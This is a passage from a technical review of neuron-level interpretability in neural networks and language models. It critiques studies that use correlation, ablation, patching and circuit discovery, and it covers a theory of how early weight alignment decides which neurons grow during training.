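The same problem arises in studies of large language models. LAPE, a popular method, identifies "language-specific" neurons by how often they activate on text in each language. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested whether such neurons matter. Their own method works backwards from the model's output through its weights to estimate how much each neuron contributed, then picks neurons whose contributions are unusually concentrated on certain inputs in one language. They set each method's neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B, did the same separately with randomly chosen groups of the same size, and tested the model on multiple-choice questions.

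| Language of the neurons and the test | Accuracy before removal (%) | LAPE neurons removed | Random neurons removed | CRANE neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 34.8 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Vietnamese | 37.2 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 22.3 |

In all three languages, zeroing the neurons chosen by activation had less effect than zeroing random ones. One plausible reason is that a neuron which rarely fires outside one language contributes little overall.

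The CRANE neurons had larger effects, but only the Vietnamese group was clearly specific to its language. Without it, the model lost 40 per cent of its Vietnamese score, 23 per cent of its English score and 19 per cent of its Chinese score. Without the English group, it lost about 24 per cent of both its English and Vietnamese scores. Removing the Chinese group lowered the Chinese score less than removing random neurons did. In a free-writing test that GPT-4o marked out of ten, removing the English group lowered the Chinese score from 2.4 to 1.2, while removing the Chinese group lowered it only to 1.5. The scores on the four-option questions were also low to begin with, given that guessing would score 25 per cent. The study is better evidence that LAPE neurons are unimportant than that CRANE neurons are specific to a language.

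*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares the average activity of 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers of GPT-2 Medium when the model is run on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on imitations written by GPT-4. The difference was significant at p < 0.05 for 27,122 neurons, compared with about 1,600 expected by chance alone. However, this is 83 per cent of the neurons tested, so the test does little to narrow down which ones might be specialised.

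Enkhbayar then removed the most discriminating neurons while the model was writing. Removing each of the top ten alone improved the style score by 8.8 per cent on average, although four of the removals made it worse. Removing 50 neurons from one layer raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons which respond to literary prose may interfere with producing it.

The experiment doesn't support this very well. The score combines only the share of short words, sentence length and the number of commas, so it could rise even as the writing got worse. Amplifying neurons that responded more to Melville also produced shorter words, longer sentences and more commas, so these features may respond to many kinds of disturbance. The experiment didn't include removing random neurons as a comparison, and removing neurons from four layers at once made the score 20.7 per cent worse.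 The paper also gives the largest standardised difference between the texts as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. The experiment still shows that a neuron's response while the model reads a kind of text poorly predicts what removing it does while the model writes.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared a correlational ranking with an interventional one directly. They gave five language models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. Their "neurons" are single output dimensions of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text. The correlational ranking used information gain:

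IG = H(Y) − Σ_b P(b) H(Y | b)

Here Y is the type of prompt (a question about a website record or an unrelated arithmetic question), H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and b is one of eight ranges of the neuron's activity. A neuron scores highly if knowing its activity removes most of the uncertainty about the type of prompt. The researchers produced the other ranking by setting each neuron to zero and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

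The rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the last they were in different heads. These results overstate the agreement, because Kadir and colleagues ranked only neurons in heads that had already passed tests of causal importance. In one of the three models where the top neurons were in the same head, only one head had passed, so they could not have been in different heads.

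Some of the disagreement between the two rankings may not mean much, because they measure different things. A neuron that detects a website record need not help to copy an address from it. Also, as with the residual stream, no nonlinearity acts on a head's output before the next weights, so there is less reason to expect a single dimension to perform the task alone. Each result comes from a single run per model, and the comparison covers only the top-ranked neuron.

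The researchers also used the neuron with the largest effect in each model to detect prompts about website records. In four models, this neuron separated them from other prompts with a score of at least 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the records came from another source and the other prompts were trivia questions, the detectors scored below chance in three of the five models. In the one model where both rankings had chosen the same neuron, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.535. Detectors that used whole heads still scored at least 0.971. The relation between one neuron's activity and the type of prompt can therefore change with the data, even when the neuron affects the answer.

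### When correlations do predict effects

Correlations are still useful for choosing which neurons to test, because one pass through a data set gives them for every neuron at once. Removing neurons one at a time requires a new pass for each, and a small language model such as Pythia-160M has 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward layers. However, a screen based on correlation could discard neurons like h₁ before anyone tested them.

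In several studies, neurons chosen by correlation mattered to the network's output. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identified 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M whose activity matched that of neurons in GPT-2. Setting these neurons to zero harmed the model's predictions much more than zeroing equally many other neurons, drawn at random from the same layers five times. The random neurons were apparently not chosen to have similar activity or weight size to the GPT-2-like neurons, which may simply have been more active.

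*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested neurons that distinguish the senses of a word, such as the financial and river senses of "bank". GPT-2 identified the intended sense 73 per cent of the time. Removing these neurons lowered its accuracy by 8 points, while removing neurons that did not distinguish the senses lowered it by less than 1. Removing neurons selective for the financial sense made the model worse at predicting sentences about banks and loans, but not at predicting sentences about river banks. The paper calls the sense-selective neurons "causally necessary", which is too strong, since the model kept most of its accuracy without them.

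*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found similarly specific but partial effects for features from a sparse autoencoder. Each of the ten features it tested in GPT-2 was most active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one feature reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.67 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) and had almost no effect on other prompts. The model was still right 98.4 per cent of the time with five features removed together, so the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it.

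In the successful cases with word senses and names, the researchers measured the specific behaviour that the selectivity pointed to. Similarly, in the image studies, selectivity predicted damage to individual classes better than overall damage. The covariance formula also implies that a neuron's correlation with the output reflects its own influence when the neuron has a substantial outgoing weight and other neurons that affect the output do not vary with it. The second condition often fails in trained networks because many neurons share inputs.

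Weak relationships can also come from noise in the measured effects. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 8,960 neurons per layer and found that removing any single neuron affected reasoning too little to measure reliably. The researchers also ranked groups of neurons by their effect on each half of the data. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. If two sets of measurements correlate at only 0.37, even a perfect predictor of the true effects would have a correlation of about √0.37, or 0.6, with either set. A low correlation between selectivity and the effect of removal is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how repeatable the effects are.

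A repeatable ranking can still be wrong. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ranked the output dimensions of the weight matrices in five language models by several methods. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the ranking by average activity was almost the same with 8 samples of text as with 128 (a correlation of 0.994). Yet removing the lowest-ranked 30 per cent of dimensions raised the model's perplexity to about 140,000, which means the model no longer worked. The ranking by integrated gradients, which estimate each dimension's contribution to the output, was slightly less repeatable (0.965), but the same test gave a perplexity of 98. The comparison may put average activity at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers ranked all layers together and some layers are naturally less active than others.

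Methods like integrated gradients need not take much more computation than correlations, but they also use the network's weights. The simplest version multiplies a neuron's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. In the exclusive-or network, the derivative for h₁ is 1, so for each input its estimated effect equals h₁, which is exactly how much y falls when h₁ is set to zero. The derivative for h₃ is zero, so its estimated effect is also zero. These estimates are exact only because y is a weighted sum of the neurons. When more nonlinear layers follow, the derivative describes only the effect of a small change in activation, and removing the neuron may have a quite different effect.

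## Removing and replacing neurons in a trained network

Removing a neuron from a trained network means replacing its output with another number, because the next layer still requires an input from it. The effect depends on the number chosen, which is why holding h₁ at zero in the exclusive-or network did more damage than holding it at its average.

### Four replacements and what they test

Suppose a neuron has activation a(x) on input x and an average activation ā over many inputs, and that it feeds a neuron in the next layer through a weight w. Its activation has a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

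a(x) = ā + (a(x) − ā)

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which removes both parts. It tests whether the network needs this neuron to be active at all.

Mean ablation sets a neuron's activation to its mean, ā, which removes only the variation across inputs. It tests whether the network depends on that variation.

Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with a(x′), its activation on another input x′. This tests whether the network depends on the value specific to the original input. Resampling is harsher than mean ablation because it supplies wrong information as well as removing the right information. If x′ is chosen at random, the average squared change in activation is twice as large as under mean ablation.

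Patching also uses the activation from another input, but the researcher chooses that input for its content. This tests whether the neuron carries that content. If it does, the output should move towards the other input's answer.

The four replacements can have very different effects. If a neuron's activation is always 2.5, setting it to zero changes the next neuron's input by −2.5w, where w is the weight connecting them, and this could be a large disruption. The other three replacements change nothing, because the neuron acts as a fixed offset and carries no information about the input.

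Replacing a neuron's activation with zero or its average can also put a network into a state it never normally reaches. For example, a neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 2 may have an average of 1, a value it never takes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this as one group's argument for preferring values from real inputs. Resampling from real inputs gives each neuron a value it can take, but the combination may still be unrealistic if one neuron's value comes from a picture of a dog and all the others come from a picture of a car.

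### Necessary and sufficient neurons

A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when a researcher removes the neuron and leaves everything else alone. It is sufficient if restoring that neuron alone brings the behaviour back. Researchers can test both with a pair of inputs, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Copying a neuron's corrupted value into the clean run tests necessity, and copying its clean value into the corrupted run tests sufficiency. (The two are easy to confuse. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) pairs them this way in its text and the other way round in a figure caption.)

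The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose two neurons, h₁ and h₂, both have activation 1 on pictures of dogs and 0 on everything else, and the rest of the network computes

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

y = g₁ − g₂

where an output of 1 means "dog".

| Picture | Intervention | h₁ + h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | None | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | h₁ set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | h₂ set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
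| Dog | Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | None | 0 | 0 |
| Car | h₁ patched from a dog picture | 1 | 1 |

Either of the two neurons is enough for the network to recognise dogs, so removing one has no effect, but removing both destroys that ability. Leavitt and Morcos cautioned against reading too much into the removal of the sentiment neuron because of this kind of redundancy.

If the output were g₂ alone, the results would reverse. Setting either neuron to zero would change the answer on a dog picture, but patching only one into a car picture would have no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls these two arrangements OR and AND, and notes that copying in each direction finds all the parts of one arrangement but misses parts of the other.

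Estimates based on derivatives also miss the redundant pair. On a dog picture, a small change in h₁ changes g₁ and g₂ equally, so the derivative of y with respect to h₁ is zero. A researcher could find the pair by removing neurons two at a time, but Pythia-160M has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, which form about 680 million pairs. In practice, a search for combinations has to start from a short list of candidates.

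### When later layers compensate

In that example, both neurons are active throughout. A network can also compensate for a removal by changing what its later layers do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and used two methods to measure each layer's effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer.

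A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit falls when the researchers replace that output with the layer's output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer's output should also disrupt any later layers that rely on it.

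Another attention layer partly compensated by increasing its own contribution. When the researchers replaced the output of layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 contributed substantially more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

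At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 10 to the logit would lower the logit by only 3. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that a component can be important even if removing it has little effect, and they apply this warning to earlier ablation studies, such as Morcos and colleagues' study of image networks. Measuring the direct effect as well would reveal the compensation.

It isn't clear why the model compensates for damage that never occurs in normal use. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this model was trained without it. Because the experiments removed whole attention or feed-forward layers, they don't show how often later layers compensate for the loss of a single neuron.

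### Eighteen neurons and a riddle

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, published an essay arguing that most neurons in modern networks can be understood individually. In one demonstration, the language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons changes the answer to "Simba", the hero, and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.91.

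These figures appear in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). Yavuz accepts the demonstration as a real causal experiment with a suitable control, but notes that the public account omits how the 18 neurons were removed, why there were 18, and what smaller parts of the group would do. Yavuz studied such questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. Each neuron can be in or out of a subset, so a group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. Testing every subset of 18 neurons would require 262,144 tests.

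Each test measures the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one particular wrong answer. If an intervention lowers the margin below zero, the wrong answer has the higher logit, and Yavuz says the answer has flipped. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons by taking the six with the largest measured effects when changed alone, and then the six with the next largest effects as estimated from derivatives. All the interventions act only at the last position in the prompt, just before the model answers.

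### A group without detectable content

Yavuz first gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options marked A and B. Setting the 12 chosen neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing any subset of the chosen neurons was almost exactly the sum of its members' individual effects. Rewording the questions barely changed the ranking of subsets by effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24 per cent.

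Zeroing these neurons removed a nearly constant signal that the rest of the network depends on. It did not show that they help the model to recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with the values they took on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed, even when the correct answer to those questions was the other letter. The neurons were therefore not passing later layers information about which letter was correct either. They behave much like the neuron that is always at 2.5. Their typical activation had a size of 2.53, and on any one question it typically differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12.

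Zeroing the group has a larger effect than zeroing random neurons, which is expected because Yavuz chose the group for the size of that effect. The comparison does not show why the effect is large, since a group that stores facts about Paris and a group that supplies a constant would both have a larger effect than random neurons. Resampling distinguishes the two because it keeps the constant and removes whatever is specific to the question.

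However, resampling can only detect information that differs between the two inputs. All of these prompts were two-option questions about capitals, so the neurons could still encode that the prompt is a question of this kind. Testing that would require replacement values from a different kind of prompt.

### Changing "Scar" to "Simba"

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps to answer. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires the model to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each of the three models used, Yavuz kept only the questions where the model answered both the full question and each separate step correctly with a reasonable margin.

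The intervention here was patching. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), recorded the activations of 12 neurons, and copied them into the run on the full question. If the neurons carry the intermediate answer, the model should tend to say "Simba".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
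| Answer flips with 12 chosen neurons patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Model's reply begins with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answer flips with 12 random neurons patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Questions with non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

These neurons are much more specific than those in the capitals study. They typically lowered the margin by 152 to 189 per cent on the question for which Yavuz had chosen them, where anything over 100 means a flip. The same neurons typically lowered it by only 9 to 18 per cent when they were applied to a different two-step question, with values from that question's own first step.

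This doesn't show that the neurons carry only the intermediate answer. Patching them with values from an unrelated two-step question that doesn't involve Simba still lowered the margin by about 85 to 92 per cent, so a good part of the effect seems to come from disrupting the correct answer. The rest seems to come from the content of the patched values. Patching from the matching first step raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7, while zeroing a separately chosen group of neurons mostly lowered the logit of the correct answer.

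Flipping the answer rarely required patching all 12 neurons. In eight of the 28 cases where patching all 12 worked, patching one was enough. On the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer, so the answer was easy to upset in more than one place. These subsets are closer to the opposite of spare copies such as the two interchangeable dog neurons, where disturbing one copy leaves the answer unchanged. The experiment does not show that either subset could produce the right answer without the other.

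Whether non-overlapping subsets exist may also depend more on the margin than on the neurons. For example, a group might contain 12 neurons that each lower the margin by 0.5 when patched, whatever happens to the others. If the margin starts at 2, any five of them flip the answer, and the group contains many pairs of non-overlapping fives. If it starts at 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. Yavuz's results are consistent with this explanation. Summing the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, and non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves less weight than the direction of the difference.

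The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group per question. It did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. Its selection method favours neurons that have an effect alone, so it would miss a pair like h₁ and h₂. The exhaustive test covers every combination of the 12 candidates, but not the many thousands of neurons outside the group.

### The case for studying neurons

None of this means that neurons are the wrong thing to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make a strong case that they are a good choice. A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour, and Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for subject–verb agreement, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They scored each set of neurons C by two measures:

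faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. M is the whole model, C is the model with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its mean, C̄ is the model with every neuron in the circuit fixed at its mean, and ∅ is the model with all neurons fixed at their means. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it. These conditions are close to sufficiency and necessity. If neurons were fixed at zero instead of their means, a circuit that included only one of the two interchangeable dog neurons would have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1 because the other dog neuron could replace it.

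Circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures. They were as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which many researchers had adopted because they thought single neurons were too muddled to use. Circuits made from activations just after the nonlinearity were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the layer's output, where no nonlinearity acts. This fits the idea that an elementwise nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special.

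Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. They multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of some other state. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and the exception was the group for the concept of a state. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, which is good evidence for a claim about what one neuron does.

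Mean ablation leaves constant signals in place, so neurons like those in Yavuz's capitals study would appear to matter little under this method. The 200 neurons therefore perform the task with the rest of the network still contributing its average activity. They are the neurons whose variation matters for the task, which is a smaller set than the neurons the task depends on.

Goodfire's claims are broader. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. This contradicts the common view that neurons with a single role are rare in large language models. Cammarata cautions that the figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.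 For example, responding to two idioms with the same meaning in different languages could be one job or two.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tests the idea by intervention. In a larger Qwen model, zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the specialised feed-forward blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The weakest neurons differ from word to word, so this result doesn't show that any particular neuron is dispensable. The researchers also had an AI model predict a neuron's strong activations from a short written description, then replaced the real values with the predictions. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. I find this test more convincing than a list of texts that activate the neuron, because it checks whether the description captures what the rest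 of the network uses.

A small share of a network's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models, with the same allowance for extra error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each word fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Single neurons can therefore be readable even when the network doesn't depend heavily on any one of them.

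### Many explanations for one network

More than one circuit in a network may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or. They ran each part of the network with everything else removed and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly.

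They then looked for ways to describe each part as a set of logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per part. There are so many because a neuron's activation can take several values, and a researcher must decide which ones count as "on". The neuron h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) from the earlier exclusive-or network has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. It computes OR if "on" means above 0.5, and AND if "on" means above 1.5. Only the OR reading can also explain that network's output, but in networks with more neurons, many readings can.

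Méloux and colleagues started from two possible algorithms for exclusive-or and searched a network for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Two different accounts of how the same network works therefore passed a strict causal test.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because less of the network was unused, but did not bring it down to one. These totals include many near-duplicates, since adding a connection that makes no difference to a working circuit gives another working circuit, so the 85 circuits are a less serious problem than the two algorithms.

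Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. In their task, a sentence mentions two people, and the model completes it with the name of the one who receives something. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With either set, the model chose the right name every time.

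A completeness test would not have revealed this. With the first set removed, the rest of the model was right only 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, even though it contained over nine tenths of the second set. The 96 shared connections may be vital, or the thousands of other connections may interfere. The two sets also share about twice as many connections as two random sets of the same sizes would.

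Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation. I'm not sure that the experiment shows this. Both sets of connections work with more than 95 per cent of the model's connections switched off, which is far from normal. The search also adjusted its choice of connections until the task succeeded, so it may partly have built a circuit out of the available pieces. The result does show that finding a small part of a network that can do a task is weak evidence that the network uses only that part.

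Having several explanations for the same behaviour matters more for some purposes than for others. Someone who wants to change a model's answers can use any group of neurons that reliably changes them, and Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be fine for practical aims like this. But a function claim is about a particular neuron, and a selection claim is also about why that neuron came to have its function. If another circuit without the neuron explains the behaviour equally well, it isn't clear that there was a single function for a neuron to take on.

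### Why removal cannot explain how a role arose

All of these interventions start from the finished weights. If two training histories ended in the same weights, every ablation, patch or other experiment on the finished model would give the same result for both. For example, the neuron that can switch Llama's answer from a capital to a state may have responded slightly to capitals from the start and stayed ahead of other neurons, or it may have begun with another role and taken on this one late in training.

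Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing a neuron after training cannot show whether the network needed to learn that neuron's role in the first place. If the neuron had been missing from the start, a neighbour might have learned the same role without hurting the network's performance. Only an intervention during training could test this.

Saved copies of a network from earlier in training record its history. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. The copies show the order in which the neuron's tuning developed, but not why this neuron, among the thousands in its layer, started with "iy", or whether starting there led to its later tuning.

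## Theory and correlations linking a neuron's early training to its final role

Saved copies of a network record which neurons came to matter. To explain why it was those neurons, a theory has to name a property they had early on and derive their later growth from it. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, proposes such a theory for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons that sort inputs into two classes. Groups of neurons race to fit the same part of the data, and the winners are those whose weights pointed closest to a useful direction early in training. (The "lottery" is the idea that some parts of a random network are lucky enough to train well on their own.)

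### How the race works

For one neuron, let u be the length of its vector of incoming weights and v the length of its vector of outgoing weights. The product a = uv measures how strongly the neuron can affect the output. Its growth depends on four other quantities:

- λ is the learning rate.
- t is the training time.
- γ is the direction in which the incoming weights should move to reduce the error. It is an average of the inputs that activate the neuron, each weighted by the network's current error on it. Inputs from the class that the neuron makes less likely count as negative. ‖γ‖ is the length of this vector.
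- δ is the angle between the incoming weights and γ. Its cosine is 1 if the neuron already points in the target direction and 0 if it points at right angles to it.

If the training steps are small, gradient descent changes the two lengths at the rates

du/dt = λ‖γ‖ cos(δ) v

dv/dt = λ‖γ‖ cos(δ) u

Each length grows in proportion to the other, because a change to the incoming weights has more effect on the output when the outgoing weights are large, and vice versa. The product rule then gives

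da/dt = u dv/dt + v du/dt = λ‖γ‖ cos(δ) (u² + v²)

The same two equations keep u² − v² constant. If both lengths start close to zero, they must become nearly equal as they grow, so u² + v² is close to 2uv, or 2a. If ‖γ‖ and δ also stay constant, the solution is

a(t) = a(0) exp(2λ‖γ‖ cos(δ) t)

Pinson gives the law without the factor of 2 in the exponent, as a(t) ~ exp(λ‖γ‖ cos(δ) t). This is correct for each length separately, but the product of the lengths grows at twice that rate.

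Suppose two neurons start at the same size, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, and train until λ‖γ‖t = 10. The first neuron's lengths each grow by a factor of e⁹, about 8,100, and the second's by e⁶, about 400. The first neuron's lengths are then about 20 times the second's, and the product of its lengths is about 400 times as large.

The neurons' growth slows because γ weights every input by its error. At the start, the network gives both classes a probability of about one half, so all the errors are the same size and ‖γ‖ is roughly constant. Once the faster neuron has grown enough to reduce the errors, ‖γ‖ shrinks for every neuron in the group. In the example, the slower neuron would have reached the faster one's size at λ‖γ‖t = 15 if the errors had stayed high. It never does, because the faster neuron has already removed most of the error. This is competition in Garson's sense, since how the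 slower neuron ends up depends on the faster one.

Larger starting weights leave less time for the neurons' lengths to diverge, because the leading neuron needs to grow less before the errors fall. If it needs to grow by a factor of only 90, for example, the errors fall at λ‖γ‖t = 5, when the ratio of lengths is only about 4.5 to 1.

### Does better alignment mean faster growth?

The derivation assumes that training proceeds in tiny steps from very small weights, that the errors have not yet fallen, and that the neuron's offset is negligible. It also assumes that the outgoing weights already point in their final direction, that each neuron responds to a fixed set of examples, and that neurons in the same race share one γ. The angle δ is assumed to change slowly compared with the lengths.

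The assumption about δ is the most doubtful, and the ratio of 20 to 1 depends on it. Gradient descent moves the incoming weights along γ, so a neuron that grows also turns towards its target. Let q = u cos(δ) be the part of the incoming weights that lies along γ. While γ is constant, the part at right angles to γ does not change, and

dq/dt = λ‖γ‖ v

dv/dt = λ‖γ‖ q

Adding these equations shows that q + v grows at the rate λ‖γ‖, which contains no cosine. All the competing neurons therefore end up growing at the same rate, and a better-aligned neuron keeps only its initial advantage. If u and v start equal in both neurons, the final ratio of lengths in the example is (0.9 + 1)/(0.6 + 1), or about 1.2 to 1. The ratio of the products is about 1.4 to 1 instead of 400 to 1.

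Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*. Their networks also have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, but learn a much simpler target, a weighted sum of the inputs. Two neurons can fit this target perfectly in essentially one way, with one pointing along the target direction and the other against it. Four or more neurons can fit it in infinitely many ways, some with no neuron pointing in either of these directions. Yet when training starts from very small weights, every neuron turns to point almost exactly along the target direction or against it, depending on the sign of its outgoing weight.

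While the network's output is still negligible, all the neurons grow at a common rate. What distinguishes them is the starting value

G = (v + q)/2

where q is now the part of the incoming weights along the direction the neuron will take. Among neurons with the same sign, each ends up with a share of the work equal to its G² divided by the sum of G² over the group. If three neurons start with G in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2, their shares are one sixth, one sixth and two thirds. Without the third neuron, the other two would have half each.

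In simulations with 4, 16 or 64 neurons, run 20 times at each width, the logarithms of the predicted and observed shares had a correlation of at least 0.948. The typical error was at most about 9 per cent. All neurons started with the same product uv, so differences in uv cannot explain the result.

This is a selection claim in the weak sense, for which Tsikouras and colleagues state the property P exactly and prove its effect. Their proof covers only very small starting weights and a linear target, and they leave larger weights and richer targets open. The neurons also take different shares of the same job, which is not what people usually mean by specialisation. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) finds a similar early phase with a harder target, exclusive-or with noisy inputs. In this phase, the neurons evolve independently, and in most of them the useful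 part of the weights grows by nearly the same factor at each step.

Early alignment can still give a neuron a large head start. Pinson's image networks have 1,024 incoming and two outgoing weights per neuron, all drawn with the same standard deviation s, so the incoming weights start with a length of about 32s and the outgoing weights with about 1.4s. If one neuron starts with a cosine of 0.1 and another with a cosine of 0, their values of q + v are about 4.6s and 1.4s. That becomes a ratio of roughly 3 to 1 in length and 11 to 1 in the product. Early alignment can therefore predict final size even if it doesn't make a neuron grow faster. Growth rates can also differ between groups of neurons that respond to different examples, because each group has its own γ.

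### Tests on photographs

Pinson tested the theory on small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, with planes and cats as one class and cars and birds as the other. Each network had 250 hidden neurons.

| Training images | Starting weights | Size against alignment before the error falls | Merging similar neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Very small | Size rises steeply with the cosine | 250 neurons become 150, and the loss rises by 0.1% |
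| 200 | Ordinary (standard deviation 0.01) | Same pattern, less clear | Harms the network |
| 2,000 | Ordinary (standard deviation 0.01) | Least clear | Harms the network |

With very small starting weights, the cosines before training predicted fairly well which neurons would end up largest. The cosines at step 500, just before the error fell, predicted this better. In the other two settings, cosines from early in training also tracked final size, but more loosely. Pinson shows these relationships in scatter plots and doesn't report correlation coefficients or the number of runs, so it's hard to say how much weaker the prediction is there.

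The theory predicts some weakening, since larger starting weights shorten the race. Pinson attributes the further weakening with 2,000 images to the network having fewer parameters than training examples, but its 250 neurons have 1,024 incoming weights each, or about 256,000 parameters in total. The more varied images may instead have divided the neurons among more races, as Pinson also suggests, and the change in batch size may have contributed.

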